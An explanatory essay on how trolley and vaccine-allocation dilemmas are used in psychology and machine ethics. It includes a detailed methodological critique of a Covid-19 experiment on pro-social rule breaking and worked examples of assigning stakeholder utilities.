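# Dilemma experiments in machine ethics: how trolley and vaccine allocation scenarios are used to study ethical choice

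## What dilemma experiments are and what they are used for

In a dilemma experiment, researchers present a scenario with conflicting moral considerations and record the respondent's choice or judgment. The scenario is usually a short written story, or vignette, and every option in it harms or fails somebody. The respondent may be a student in a laboratory, a visitor to a website, a robot or a language model. Philosophers invented many of the scenarios to test moral principles. Psychologists later used them to study how people think, and computer scientists used them to guide and test machines. The trolley problem is the best known, and most later designers have copied it or tried to improve on it.

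### The switch and the footbridge

The trolley problem originated with a runaway tram in the British philosopher Philippa Foot's (1967) paper on abortion, *The Problem of Abortion and the Doctrine of the Double Effect*. The doctrine holds that a person may sometimes cause a harm as a foreseen side effect even though it would be wrong to aim at that harm. Foot compared two cases. In the first, the driver of a runaway tram can only steer from one narrow track onto another, with five men working on one and one man on the other. In the second, a judge can stop a mob from killing five hostages only by framing an innocent man and having him executed. Both choices would sacrifice one person to save five, but people readily agree that the driver should steer towards the one man, while most are appalled by the judge's plan.

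Foot explained the difference without the doctrine of double effect. The driver will injure somebody whatever he does, so two duties not to injure conflict, and he should do the least injury he can. The judge would be injuring someone to aid others, and the duty to aid is generally weaker than the duty not to injure.

The American philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson, who gave the problem its name, found a case that this explanation does not fit. In *The Trolley Problem*, Thomson (1985) replaced the driver with a bystander near a switch, who can either do nothing and let five people die or throw the switch and kill one. If killing one is worse than letting five die, the bystander should leave the switch alone, but Thomson thought it permissible to throw it. Researchers now call this the switch case.

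The bystander case is usually paired with the footbridge case, which Lillehammer, writing in a later essay collection also called *The Trolley Problem*, traces to an article Thomson published in 1976. A very large man is leaning over the railing of a bridge above the track. Pushing him off would kill him, but his body would stop the trolley before it reached the five. In 1985 Thomson held that both agents take a threat that already hangs over five people and make it threaten one instead. She thought the difference was that shoving a person infringes his rights even if he comes to no harm, while turning a trolley onto another track does not in itself infringe anyone's rights. Thomson later changed her mind and denied that the bystander may turn the trolley, so philosophers have not settled even the easier case.

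*Using Virtual Reality to Assess Ethical Decisions in Road Traffic Scenarios* credits the psychologist Joshua Greene and colleagues with the usual finding that most people would pull the lever and only a minority would push the man. The gap between the two cases is more consistent than either percentage. In *Universals and variations in moral decisions made in 42 countries*, Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2020) analysed the answers of 70,000 website visitors. Averaged across countries, 81% chose to sacrifice the one person in the switch case and 51%, a slight majority, did so in the footbridge case. The visitors were self-selected, and the researchers estimate that about a third were young, college-educated men, but in every country more people accepted the sacrifice in the switch case. Philosophers were less willing to accept it in either case but also favoured switching over pushing. In PhilPeople's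 2020 survey, 63% favoured switching and 13% opposed it, while 22% favoured pushing and 56% opposed it.

### Utilitarian and deontological answers

Most of the vocabulary for these answers comes from two families of moral theory. On a utilitarian view, the right action is the one that produces the greatest total benefit to everyone it affects. On a deontological view, an action is right if it respects certain rules, duties or rights, and a greater total benefit does not automatically excuse breaking them. *Implementations in Machine Ethics* (Tolmeijer, Kneer and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the difference with a woman who steps in when teenagers harass an elderly man on the subway. A utilitarian approves because the man's relief outweighs the teenagers' lost amusement, and a deontologist approves because there is a duty to help people in distress.

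The two theories agree about the subway, but they can disagree about sacrificial dilemmas, where harming one party would save a larger number. Researchers find these dilemmas useful for that reason.

Anyone whom the choice benefits or harms is a stakeholder. Stakeholder utility is the gain or loss that the scenario, or the designer of a machine, assigns to a stakeholder under each option. In a simple trolley case, if each survivor counts as 1 and each death as 0, turning the trolley gives a total of 5 and leaving it alone gives 1. Pushing the man off the footbridge also gives 5 against 1. A calculation based only on survivors therefore gives the same result in both cases, so people who answer them differently must be responding to something other than the number of survivors. In less simple scenarios, the values are open to argument. Tolmeijer and colleagues note that designers may prefer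 to measure well-being, that different measures can favour different actions, and that adding up results across people may be inappropriate.

Psychologists often name answers to dilemmas after moral theories. In *Individual and Environmental Correlates of Adolescents’ Moral Decision-Making in Moral Dilemmas*, for example, calling the sacrifice "morally acceptable" counts as a utilitarian judgment and rejecting it counts as a deontological one. A person's reasons for an answer may not come from the theory it is named after. Foot thought the driver should steer towards the one man, which is the utilitarian response, but she defended it with an argument about duties. In an essay that Lillehammer summarises, Guy Kahane and Jim Everett argue that some responses psychologists call utilitarian are only loosely connected to what philosophers have meant by the word.

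### Three uses of the same question

Suppose 81% of respondents say they would divert the trolley. A psychologist would mainly compare this figure with the one for another scenario. A company writing rules for a driverless car might treat it as a measure of public support. An engineer might treat the majority's choice as the correct one for a robot to make. These uses require different evidence, so a result that works well for one can be nearly useless for another.

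*Moral Hypocrisy on the Basis of Construal Level* gives two reasons why psychologists like using dilemmas to study human judgment. Researchers can systematically vary the features of a story and see how the answers change, and the stories are good at producing moral conflict. The dilemmas don't need a correct answer. A study succeeds if the researcher can trace a difference in answers to a particular feature of the story, and if that feature is the one under study. The second condition concerns construct validity, which is whether a measure captures what it is said to measure.

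As Awad and colleagues point out, the footbridge case differs from the switch case in two important ways. The agent uses personal force, and the man's death is the means of saving the five rather than a side effect, as it is in the switch case. Comparing only these two cases therefore cannot show which difference matters. Thomson had already described a case that helps separate them, in which the side track loops back towards the five, so that the trolley would reach them if the one man's body did not stop it. Nobody pushes anyone, but saving the five depends on his being there. The separation is imperfect, though, because many people find it hard to decide whether the agent in the loop case intends the death or only foresees it.

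A second use is to collect public preferences as a guide to the rules a machine should follow. The most famous example is the Moral Machine, a website that asks visitors whom a driverless car should spare. For this to work, the respondents must resemble the people who will have to live with the machine, and the choices on the screen must resemble the ones it will face. The second requirement concerns external validity, which is whether a result holds outside the experiment. A self-selected sample does limited damage when a researcher compares how readily the same visitors accept the sacrifices in two stories, but it is a much bigger problem when the researcher wants to know what the public prefers.

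Even a perfect survey of what most people want would not settle what a machine ought to do. Tolmeijer and colleagues observe that a single nation may split roughly in half over a question such as euthanasia, and that even wide agreement can be wrong, since large parts of the world once agreed that slavery was acceptable. Preference data can inform whoever writes the rules, but somebody still has to defend the decision to follow or overrule the majority.

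Finally, dilemma experiments are used to test artificial agents. This use belongs to machine ethics, which studies how machines' behaviour affects human users and other machines, and how to build machines that act ethically on their own. Nallur (2020) found in *Landscape of Machine Implemented Ethics* that simulated dilemmas were the most popular way to evaluate such machines, and that the trolley problem was the most common dilemma. Designers counted an implementation as successful if it resolved the dilemma in a particular way.

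The value of such a success depends on where the expected answer came from. If an engineer has built a program to minimise deaths, running it on the switch case checks whether the program works as intended. This is a modest but useful result, because small coding errors can matter. Nallur describes an experimental robot whose priorities one such error could have reversed. To show that an agent acts ethically, a tester also needs a standard that does not simply repeat the designer's own choices. Tolmeijer and colleagues consider public opinion, expert opinion and the law as standards and find problems with each. Experts in ethics disagree on fundamental points, and the law barely regulates most everyday conduct, including most lying. Critics also object that a true dilemma has no correct answer to test against. At a minimum, success would mean that the agent's choices match a standard with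 some independent justification, even in cases nobody prepared the agent for.

### Dilemmas about scarce resources

Foot's article contains another pair of cases, which drew less attention than the tram. In one, doctors are about to give a patient the whole supply of a scarce drug, which he needs to survive, when five more patients arrive, each of whom could live on a fifth of it. This is an allocation dilemma, a choice about who receives a resource when there isn't enough for everyone who needs it. Foot thought that the doctors should save the five. The case lacks the feature that makes the footbridge so troubling, because the doctors are choosing whom to aid and don't have to injure anyone.

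The groups on the trolley tracks differ only in size, but in real allocation the candidates for a vaccine or a hospital bed also differ in age, risk and how much the treatment would help them, so "save the most" is no longer a clear instruction. *Principles for allocation of scarce medical interventions* (Persad, Wertheimer and Emanuel, 2009) describes a choice between one 20-year-old who might live another 60 years and three 70-year-olds who could each live another 10. Treating the three would save more lives, but treating the 20-year-old could save more years of life, 60 rather than 30.

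Unlike trolley dilemmas, vaccine dilemmas often involve an existing rule. Health authorities publish priority lists for vaccines, so the person deciding must also consider whether to depart from the list. In *Immune Moral Models*, Ramanayake, Wicke and Nallur (2021) built a Covid-19 vaccination experiment around this conflict. A dose could go to someone in a high-risk group, as the rule required, or to a celebrity who might persuade people with doubts about the vaccine. Choosing the celebrity for that reason would be pro-social rule breaking, which means deliberately breaking a rule to benefit other people.

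The word "might" makes the outcome in that story uncertain, because a celebrity's endorsement could change many minds or hardly any. People's answers therefore mix a moral view with a forecast, and two people with identical values may choose differently because one expects the endorsement to change fewer minds. A trolley vignette, by contrast, stipulates that whoever is on the track will die, although Foot remarked that a real man might find a foothold on the side of the tunnel and survive.

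A lottery is also a realistic option in allocation scenarios, because drawing lots is an established policy for scarce medicine. The philosopher John Taurek asked whether the numbers should count when one can save either five people or one, and Thomson suggests that Taurek might have flipped a coin even for the trolley. If experimenters leave a lottery off the list of answers, they can't learn how many respondents would have chosen it.

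Persad and colleagues sort the main principles for allocating scarce medical resources into four groups, and vaccines provide an example of each. One group aims to produce the greatest benefit, measured in either lives or years of life saved. Past American policy on pandemic flu vaccine aimed to save the most lives.

Another approach gives priority to the worst off, who could be defined as the people who are sickest now or those who have had the least life so far. Persad and colleagues reject "sickest first", partly because it neglects people who will become just as ill later. They are more sympathetic to putting the young first, as a newer American flu vaccine proposal did, but they think it wrong to always put a baby before a 20-year-old.

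Lotteries are meant to give everyone an equal chance, and authorities have used them to distribute vaccines. First come, first served instead favors people who hear the news early and have time to queue. Planners in New York State worried that in a flu pandemic the vaccine would go to whoever could push to the front of the line.

The last group of principles favours people who are, or have been, useful to others. Workers who make flu vaccine may receive it early because their health helps to protect everyone else. Volunteers who took risks in vaccine research may also get priority, as a reward for past service.

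Persad and colleagues argue that no single principle is enough and that any acceptable system has to combine several. They propose a system that favours younger people who have not yet lived a complete life, and that also considers prognosis and the number of lives saved, uses lotteries and, in some public health emergencies, considers usefulness. They acknowledge that people disagree about which principles to include and how to balance them.

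The argument for giving the celebrity a dose rests entirely on usefulness, meaning the infections it might prevent in others. Judgments of usefulness have a poor record. In the 1960s, a Seattle committee that rationed dialysis machines drew criticism for favouring parents and churchgoers. Participants may refuse the celebrity because they are loyal to the priority rule, doubt that the endorsement would work, or dislike ranking people by their value to society. A researcher who recorded only the choice would classify them all as deontological.

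## Writing the scenario: a vaccination experiment step by step

Ramanayake and colleagues wanted to know when people break rules for the benefit of others. They wrote a new dilemma because they found the ones that AI researchers commonly use too simple and too far from real life. Their scenario is set in a vaccination centre, which, unlike the trolley problem, has an official schedule that can be broken. The harm of breaking it varies, because waiting for a dose is more dangerous for some people than for others.

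Ramanayake and colleagues became interested in rule breaking because of an engineering problem. A machine that follows fixed rules behaves well only in situations its designers foresaw. A driverless car should normally stay on its side of a double white line, for example, but crossing the line may be the only way to avoid a crash. Designers can write an exception for that case, but they can't anticipate every case that needs one. But a car that broke the rules for every small gain would drive recklessly. The researchers therefore set out to learn when people think a rule should give way, so that designers could build machines that break rules in similar cases.

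### Breaking rules to help other people

The idea of pro-social rule breaking comes from workplace research. In *Doing the Job Well*, Morrison (2006) drew on interviews to identify three main kinds: breaking rules to do one's own work more efficiently, to help a colleague or subordinate, or to give customers better service. In *Breaking rules for the right reasons?*, Dahling, Chau and colleagues (2010) imagine a waiter who breaks restaurant policy to calm an upset customer with a free dessert. They report that about 64% of participants in one of Morrison's studies could describe a time they had broken a rule for pro-social reasons.

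The behaviour must be deliberate and mainly meant to help. Dahling and colleagues point out that it must also break a rule that is explicit and in force. Breaking a rule that the employee has never heard of, or one that everybody regards as defunct, does not count.

In *Patients, Protocols, and Prosocial Behavior*, Borry and Henderson (2020) found that emergency medical staff were also likely to depart from a protocol when it did not fit the patient's immediate needs or when breaking it would probably lead to a better outcome. A paramedic can see the patient who will benefit, but the vaccine volunteer would be letting down people on the day's list for the sake of strangers, who would benefit only if public opinion changed.

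Good intentions don't guarantee good results or approval. Baskin, Vardaman and Hancock (2016), in *The Role of Ethical Climate and Moral Disengagement*, warn that employees often don't know why a rule exists and so can't foresee what will happen if they break it. Dahling and colleagues found that employees who did more pro-social rule breaking received lower performance ratings from supervisors and coworkers.

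Motives are often mixed, too. Baskin and colleagues describe a sales associate who exceeds a 15% discount limit to keep an important client, which helps the company but also protects the associate's commission. In their survey of 274 working adults, people who saw their workplace as self-interested reported more pro-social rule breaking. People who saw it as caring reported less, although the researchers had predicted they would report more.

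In the vaccine dilemma, the volunteer has nothing personal to gain or lose. This rules out a selfish motive, which makes the answers easier to interpret. It also removes the risk of punishment that a real rule breaker would face, so people may be more willing to break the rule in the questionnaire than at work.

### The volunteer's decision

Each participant imagined volunteering at a local Covid-19 vaccination centre with a limited supply of doses. The government has announced the order of priority: frontline health workers, then people over 75, then people aged 50 to 75, then everyone under 50. A local government official calls about an outreach initiative that would let the centre give some of its doses to selected local celebrities, aged 20 to 40, who will promote the vaccine. The volunteer decides whether to take part. Anyone who loses a dose to a celebrity has to wait two more weeks.

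The opposing consideration is the safety of 300 people in the region who cannot receive the vaccine because of compromised immune systems. They would be safer if more of the people around them had it. Ramanayake and colleagues based the story's premises on the pandemic. Experts thought that 60–70% of a population would need vaccination to protect people like these, but in a 2020 Ipsos survey only 53% of people in South Africa, 43% in Russia and 40% in France intended to get it. As evidence that celebrities could make a difference, the researchers cite a study of how opinion on Covid-19 shifted after the actor Tom Hanks caught the virus.

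In the scenario, the volunteer has to set the celebrities' doses aside at the start of the day. Otherwise a respondent could avoid the conflict by suggesting that the celebrities take whatever is left at closing time.

The experiment had three versions, which differed in whose turn it was:

- In the high-risk version, frontline health workers are next. Infection rates in the country are high, and a health worker who waits two more weeks is at high risk.
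- In the medium-risk version, people over 75 are next. Restrictions on movement give them a low chance of catching the virus, but a high chance of dying if they do.
- In the low-risk version, people aged 50 to 75 are next. Their chance of infection is low, and their chance of dying is slightly higher than that of younger people.

Each participant read only one version (a between-subject design), so nobody could compare versions and adjust an answer to look consistent. But the three groups may differ, which is why researchers normally assign people to versions at random. Ramanayake and colleagues do not say whether they did. They paid workers on the crowdsourcing site Amazon Mechanical Turk $0.40 each, then added unpaid volunteers from Facebook, Reddit and other social networks until every version had at least 50 responses. If one group had more volunteers than another, some of the difference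 in their answers could come from who was in each group.

The respondents were 99 men and 57 women, 156 people in total, with an average age of 33. The reported averages imply that 52 people received the high-risk version, 53 the medium-risk and 51 the low-risk. Few respondents can have been old enough to belong to either of the older groups whose doses they were allocating.

### Three ways to measure willingness

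Participants first stated the highest percentage of scheduled people they would reschedule to free doses for celebrities. Ramanayake and colleagues treat this percentage as the most harm a participant would accept in exchange for the benefit to society. They expected the percentage to fall as the risk to the people waiting rose.

Next, participants gave the smallest percentage of people whom the celebrities should convince. This persuasion threshold represents the smallest benefit that would justify breaking the rule. The researchers expected it to be the same in all three versions, arguing that putting people at any level of risk is pointless if society doesn't gain.

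Because people can name conditions for breaking a rule and still be unwilling to break it, participants also answered six questions about how likely they were to break the rule. The questions were adapted from a scale by Morrison. Higher scores mean greater readiness, and the researchers expected scores to fall as the risk rose.

Morrison designed her scale for her own workplace vignettes, in which participants were more willing to break a rule if the job gave them more autonomy or if colleagues had already broken it. Because the scale was closely tied to those vignettes, Dahling and colleagues later wrote a 13-item version for general use. Ramanayake and colleagues instead reworded Morrison's six items to fit the vaccination centre, and they report no check that the new wording still measured a single attitude. A high score might also come from someone who has little respect for rules in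 general. Hennigan and Cohn (2022), in *Breaking Rules for Moral Reasons*, have since developed a scale with separate parts for pro-social and antisocial rule breaking, which would help to distinguish such people from those who break rules to help others.

### Results

The table gives the average for each group, with the standard deviation, a measure of how widely the answers varied, in brackets.

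| Measure | High risk (health workers) | Medium risk (over 75) | Low risk (50 to 75) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest share rescheduled | 22.4% (29.1) | 34.7% (29.3) | 49.8% (29.2) |
| Smallest share persuaded | 32.8% (26.4) | 42.6% (30.2) | 43.6% (24.9) |
| Score on Morrison's scale | 2.10 (0.85) | 2.47 (0.84) | 3.02 (0.81) |

Participants were more willing to break the rule in the lower-risk versions. The high-risk and low-risk groups differed by 0.93 standard deviations in the share rescheduled and 1.11 in the scale score, both large by the usual conventions. The medium-risk and low-risk groups differed by 0.51 and 0.66 on the same measures.

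The difference between delaying health workers and delaying people over 75 is less certain. The gap in the share rescheduled was 0.42 standard deviations and not statistically significant (p = 0.053), while the gap in the scale score was 0.44 and just significant (p = 0.039). The two results are practically the same but fall on either side of the conventional cutoff of 0.05. The researchers used one-sided tests, which can detect a difference only in the predicted direction. With two-sided tests, the p-values would double and neither gap would be significant, though the low-risk group would still differ significantly from both of the others.

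The persuasion threshold did not differ significantly between the versions (p = 0.09). Ramanayake and colleagues conclude that the benefit people demand does not depend on the harm, but the test does not establish this, because a study of this size can easily miss a real difference. The high-risk group asked for almost 11 percentage points less persuasion than the low-risk group, or about 0.42 standard deviations. The difference in the share rescheduled, which narrowly missed significance, was just as large. The direction is odd, since one would expect people to demand more in return for endangering nurses. Perhaps participants who had just agreed to release only a few doses thought it unfair to expect much from a few celebrities.

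Ramanayake and colleagues do not report the range of Morrison's scale, which we need to judge how willing participants were to break the rule. If the items ran from 1 to 5, the low-risk group's average of 3.02 was almost exactly neutral, and the other two groups leaned against breaking the rule. If they ran from 1 to 7, all three groups leaned against it. In either of these common formats, no group was clearly willing on average. The researchers nevertheless take the results as confirmation that pro-social rule breaking occurs in this dilemma. Some individuals probably were willing, but we can't tell from the averages how many.

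People who read the same version also disagreed widely. The version accounts for about 13% of the variation in the share rescheduled and 17% of the variation in scale scores. In the low-risk group, the average share rescheduled was 49.8%, but individual answers ranged widely over the scale. The group's average and standard deviation were almost exactly what random numbers from 1 to 100 would produce (about 50 and 29). This doesn't mean that people were guessing, since the questionnaire included checks for inattentive respondents and guessing would not explain why the other groups gave lower numbers.

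### Problems with the questions and the figures

Participants had to enter a number from 1 to 100. The researchers acknowledge that this was a forced choice, because nobody could enter zero and refuse to break the rule. The effect on the averages would have been tiny if every objector had entered 1, but someone who rejects the whole plan may instead read the question as "if this has to happen, how far should it go?" and enter 20. The high-risk group's 22.4% therefore does not reliably estimate the share of health workers whom people would be willing to delay. Objectors had no suitable answer to the persuasion question either, since even answering 100 would mean accepting that convincing everybody was enough.

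The percentages are also vague. Ramanayake and colleagues interpret the persuasion threshold as a share of people who were previously sceptical, but the question referred to people in the community. In a town of 1,000 with 400 sceptics, persuading 40% could mean 160 people or 400. The percentage rescheduled has a definite meaning only if participants know how many doses there are. The researchers mention 100 doses when they discuss their results, but not when they describe the scenario. With 100 doses, the low-risk group's average would be about 50 local celebrities in a single day, which suggests that many participants had no particular number in mind.

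The reporting also contains two errors. Before comparing the groups, the researchers ran a Levene test, which checks whether answers vary to a similar degree in each group. They report identical results for the persuasion threshold and the scale score (W = 0.8690, p = 0.4214). Two different sets of answers would almost never produce the same figures, so one pair is presumably a copying error. The analysis of the scale score also lists a sum of squares as 2.355, which should be about 22.36, judging by the other figures. Ramanayake and colleagues left both errors in the 2022 journal version. Neither seems to affect the conclusions, because the standard deviations are similar enough across groups for the comparisons they made.

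The distribution of the answers is a more substantive statistical concern. The researchers note that their method is reliable unless the answers are highly skewed or vary much more in one group than in another, but they report a test only for the variation. In the high-risk group, the standard deviation of the share rescheduled is larger than the average. Since nobody could answer below 1, this is possible only if many people gave low numbers and some gave much higher ones. With about 50 people in each group, the large gap between the high-risk and low-risk versions would probably still appear under a method better suited to skewed answers, but the borderline results might not.

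### More than the risk changed

Ramanayake and colleagues attribute the differences between groups to the risk that rescheduled people would face. But the three versions describe different people as well as different risks, so either could explain the result. Researchers call a comparison confounded when something else changes along with the factor they want to study.

Occupation and age both change between versions of the scenario. A participant may refuse to delay a nurse's dose because the nurse is in danger, because a sick nurse cannot treat patients, or out of gratitude for the nurse's work. Participants may also think the old or the young should come first for reasons unrelated to the chance of infection.

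Even the ranking of the risks is debatable. The health worker is more likely to catch the virus, while the person over 75 is more likely to die of it. If 5% of unvaccinated health workers caught it in two weeks and 1 in 500 of those infected died, the delay would cause one death per 10,000 health workers. If only 0.5% of people over 75 caught it but 8% of those died, the delay would cause four deaths per 10,000. These numbers are invented, but they fit the descriptions, and under them the "medium" risk of death is four times the "high" one. A participant who reasoned this way would rank the versions differently from the researchers.

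The versions also differ in how serious the rule breaking is. The celebrities are between 20 and 40, which puts them in the last group on the government's list. In the health-worker version, they skip all three groups ahead of them. In the version with people aged 50 to 75, the celebrities' own group is next, so they skip only one. Ramanayake and colleagues cite earlier research on cutting in line, in which people's acceptance varied with what the person cutting in and the person at the front stood to gain or lose, and in some cases with the place alone. Participants in the vaccine experiment may have been more tolerant in the low-risk version simply because the celebrities skipped fewer groups.

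The combined differences made the scenario realistic, because it followed a recognisable vaccine rollout in which one priority group comes after another. The experiment gives some evidence about the stage of such a rollout at which people would be most likely to tolerate an exception, but it can't show that their tolerance depends on risk.

### Does the volunteer break a rule?

The government made the schedule, and a government official offers the exception, so a volunteer who accepts could reasonably claim to be following the latest instructions. In that case, the scenario does not involve pro-social rule breaking as Morrison and Dahling define it, because the authority that made the rule has allowed the exception.

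Ramanayake and colleagues reply that the schedule is public, so a volunteer who gives doses to celebrities is knowingly breaking a social rule. This reply has some merit, because people waiting for their turn would probably see celebrities being favoured, whatever an official had said on the telephone, and a local official might not have the authority to override a national plan. But participants would have had to work this out for themselves.

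This ambiguity threatens construct validity because the same answer could have opposite meanings. One participant may give doses to celebrities to defy the schedule and another to obey the official, but both would appear ready to break a rule. The questionnaire also asked about participants' appetite for risk, how they weighed benefits and harms, and which moral principles they preferred. These answers might have helped to separate the possible motives, but the researchers left them for future work.

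### From the answers to rules for machines

Ramanayake and colleagues derive three design principles for an artificial agent that can break rules for pro-social reasons. The agent should break a rule when the harm is low and the benefit is high. It should put more effort into increasing the benefit when the harm is low. It should break a rule only when it expects a significantly large benefit.

The advice about low harm has the best support. Participants were less willing to break the rule in the versions that the researchers classed as riskier, and the difference between the extremes was large. But the versions also differed in ways other than risk, so risk may not have been the reason. The advice about high benefit has weaker support, because the experiment never varied the benefit. To test it, researchers would have to tell one group that the celebrities will persuade a few people and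 another group that they will persuade thousands.

Very little evidence supports the rule about effort. It comes from the finding that participants would reschedule more people when the risk was lower, but agreeing to release more doses is not the same as working harder to produce a benefit. Participants could not make the outreach campaign more effective.

The researchers support the rule about a significantly large benefit by pointing out that even the lowest average persuasion threshold was above 32%, but they don't explain why a third should count as large. The average also combines people who demanded a great deal with people who demanded almost nothing, and it comes from a question that participants could read in at least two ways, so an engineer could not use this figure to set a threshold for a real machine.

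The paper also makes a stricter recommendation, that a machine should never achieve a gain by causing significant harm to some of its stakeholders. The answers do not support an absolute rule. When the people waiting were health workers at high risk, participants still named an average of 22.4%, although some might have preferred zero. The researchers also argue that the answers differ from a pure utilitarian's, but this assumes that a utilitarian would give every dose to celebrities, which is contestable.

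Ramanayake and colleagues describe their scenarios as very simplified, with decisions and consequences fixed in advance, and they warn that the results might not hold if a third option, such as doing nothing, were available. They defend the restriction to two options partly by arguing that designers of current AI systems have to work with a known set of actions. They also say that harm and benefit alone can't determine when a machine should break a rule, and that the decision should also depend on the machine's role, how other agents behave, and what would happen if everyone felt free to break it.

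They call for further tests in several fields, with more sophisticated scenarios. Nobody appears to have repeated the vaccination experiment, so the results rest on one sample of 156 people and one scenario. Later work, including Ramanayake and Nallur (2024), turned to robots that care for elderly people.

### Lessons for writing a scenario

The safest way to study a factor is to change it and keep everything else the same. To find out whether risk matters, a researcher could describe everyone who might lose a dose as a 60-year-old office worker. One group of participants would read that the delay adds a 1 in 10,000 chance of death, and the other a 1 in 1,000 chance. Giving numbers prevents participants from supplying their own idea of a "high" risk, although they may still find such small probabilities hard to imagine.

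If the researcher also wants to know whether occupation matters, two more versions can describe 60-year-old nurses at the same two levels of risk. The researcher can then isolate the effect of occupation by comparing nurses with office workers at equal risk, and the effect of risk by comparing the two levels within each occupation. Also varying whether the number of people persuaded is small or large would bring the total to eight versions. With 156 participants, each version would get about 20, so a researcher with a small budget may have to choose one question.

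The scenario needs to define the rule as carefully as the risk. In a clearer version, the caller might be a celebrity's manager instead of an official, and the volunteer would know that the schedule allows no exceptions. After the decision, the researcher could ask participants whether they thought the volunteer had broken a rule. If many said no, the story would have failed to create the intended conflict.

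Participants will also look for alternatives that the writer has not considered. The celebrities could praise the vaccine without receiving it early, or promise to have it on camera when their turn comes. A participant who thinks of this may reject the plan as unnecessary, and the researcher may mistake the answer for loyalty to the schedule. The writer can run a small pilot in which people explain their decisions in their own words, then revise the story to rule out those alternatives.

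Each of these fixes lengthens the vignette, and people who earn 40 cents for a questionnaire may not read every line. A few factual questions before the dilemma, such as who made the schedule and how long the delay would last, would show whether participants had understood the situation.

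## Assigning stakeholder utilities

The vaccination scenario describes its risks only in words, such as "high risk" and "low chance". Participants can respond without doing arithmetic, but working out which option has the greatest total benefit requires numbers. A designer who wants a machine to make the choice has to supply them.

### What the designer has to decide

The designer must first decide who counts as a stakeholder. Ramanayake and colleagues consider two stakeholders, the people who lose their place in the schedule and society as a whole, and within society they single out the 300 people with compromised immune systems. They say less about the people the celebrities persuade to get vaccinated, who may gain the most because the vaccine protects them directly. Stakeholders can also change with the setting. In the researchers' example, a care-home robot's video call to a patient's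 family affects only the patient and the family if the patient is in a private room, but in a shared lounge it may invade the privacy of everyone else present.

The designer must next decide what to measure. A count of deaths ignores serious illness and treats a death at 30 like a death at 85. Life-years distinguish the two, but they make an old person's death count for less. A count of infections treats mild and fatal cases alike. The designer must also state the probability of each outcome or leave respondents to guess it, as the vaccination scenario did.

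The designer then has to put different people's gains and losses on one scale, and people's own ratings are a poor way to do this. If one person rates the badness of a two-week delay as 8 out of 10 and another rates it as 4, the delay may really be twice as bad for the first person, or the two may just use the numbers differently. Rescaling everyone's ratings to run from 0 to 1 gives each person the same influence, but then someone who faces a minor inconvenience counts as much as someone who faces death. Counting deaths and treating them all as equal avoids the problem, but only until the designer needs to include other harms. *Uncertain Machine Ethics Planning* (Kolker, Fraga Pereira and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a designer who scores an injury as −10 and a death as −100. Ten injuries are then as bad as a death, which few people would accept.

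Finally, the designer needs an aggregation rule to combine the separate gains and losses into one decision. Adding them up is the simplest rule, but *Designing Fiduciary Artificial Intelligence* (2023) cites Seth Baum's argument that picking any aggregation rule is a moral choice. Voting doesn't avoid this choice. *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* (2020) notes that voting procedures seem unable to settle who has standing, how to measure their interests and how to aggregate them, since a vote already needs answers to all of these.

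### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose the volunteer moves twenty doses to celebrities. The delay raises each waiting person's risk of infection, and some of those infected die.

| Who waits (researchers' label) | Added risk of infection | Risk of death once infected | Added risk of death per person | Expected deaths among 20 people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Health workers (high risk) | 2% | 0.2% | 4 in 100,000 | 0.0008 |
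| Over 75 (medium risk) | 0.4% | 10% | 40 in 100,000 | 0.008 |
| 50 to 75 (low risk) | 0.4% | 1% | 4 in 100,000 | 0.0008 |

The last column is the number of people multiplied by the two risks. An expected 0.008 deaths means that if a thousand centres made the same choice, about eight people would die as a result. The "medium" group again has the most to lose, ten times as much as either the "high" or the "low" group.

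Suppose each of the 300 people with weak immune systems has a 5% chance of dying if infected. The scenario leaves open how much the celebrities' campaign lowers the group's infection risk. If it lowers the risk by one percentage point, it averts 300 × 0.01 × 0.05 = 0.15 deaths. If it lowers the risk by only 0.01 of a percentage point, it averts 0.0015 deaths.

A designer could apply several rules to these numbers. One is to maximize total benefit, which means moving the doses if that averts more deaths than it causes. Another is to compare the largest loss any individual would suffer under each option and choose the option where that loss is smaller. A cautious designer might instead keep to the schedule unless the benefit of breaking it is at least ten times the harm.

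| Rule | Small benefit (0.0015 deaths averted) | Large benefit (0.15 deaths averted) |
|---|---|---|
| Greatest total benefit | Move doses from health workers and ages 50 to 75, but not from over-75s | Move doses in all three versions |
| Smallest largest individual loss | Move none | Move doses in all three versions |
| Benefit at least ten times the harm | Move none | Move doses in all three versions |

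In the small-benefit case, the benefit of 0.0015 is more than a harm of 0.0008 but less than one of 0.008, so moving the doses gives the better total in two versions out of three. The individual rule forbids the move because keeping to the schedule adds a risk of only 0.5 in 100,000 for each of the 300 people, while moving the doses adds at least 4 in 100,000 for each person who waits. The tenfold rule also forbids it, since the benefit is at most 1.9 times the harm.

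In the large-benefit case, each of the 300 would lose 50 in 100,000 if the volunteer kept to the schedule, which is more than anyone in the queue would lose. The benefit is also more than 18 times the harm in every version. All the rules therefore agree, so a participant's decision to move the doses doesn't show which rule they follow. To tell the rules apart, the experimenter has to choose numbers on which they disagree. For example, if the death risk for infected over-75s were 13% rather than 10%, each of them would lose 52 in 100,000. A participant following the individual rule would then leave their doses alone, while one following either of the other two rules would still move them.

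Changing the measure can matter as much as changing the rule. If the designer counts infections, the delay causes an expected 0.4 infections among the twenty health workers and 0.08 in each of the other groups. Health workers then have the most to lose, as the researchers' labels suggest. The small-benefit campaign prevents only 0.03 infections, so the greatest-total rule would no longer justify moving any doses. If the designer instead counts life-years, and a health worker who dies loses 40 years, a person over 75 loses 8 and everyone else loses 20, the small-benefit campaign saves 0.03 life-years. The delay loses 0.032 life-years among health workers, 0.064 among over-75s and 0.016 among people aged 50 to 75, so only people aged 50 to 75 would give up their doses.

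### Would a utilitarian give away every dose?

Ramanayake and colleagues contrast their participants with pure utilitarians, who they assume would give all 100 doses to celebrities in every version because more than 300 people with compromised immune systems stand to benefit. They liken this choice to a medical program that would let one patient die and use that patient's organs to save five others.

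The argument depends on the number of people on each side, but a utilitarian would also consider how much each person gains or loses. With the invented risks above, taking twenty doses from people over 75 is worthwhile only if it lowers the infection risk of the 300 by more than about 0.053 percentage points. If the doses come from either of the other two groups, the threshold is about 0.005 points. Readers can't tell from the story whether local celebrities would bring about either reduction.

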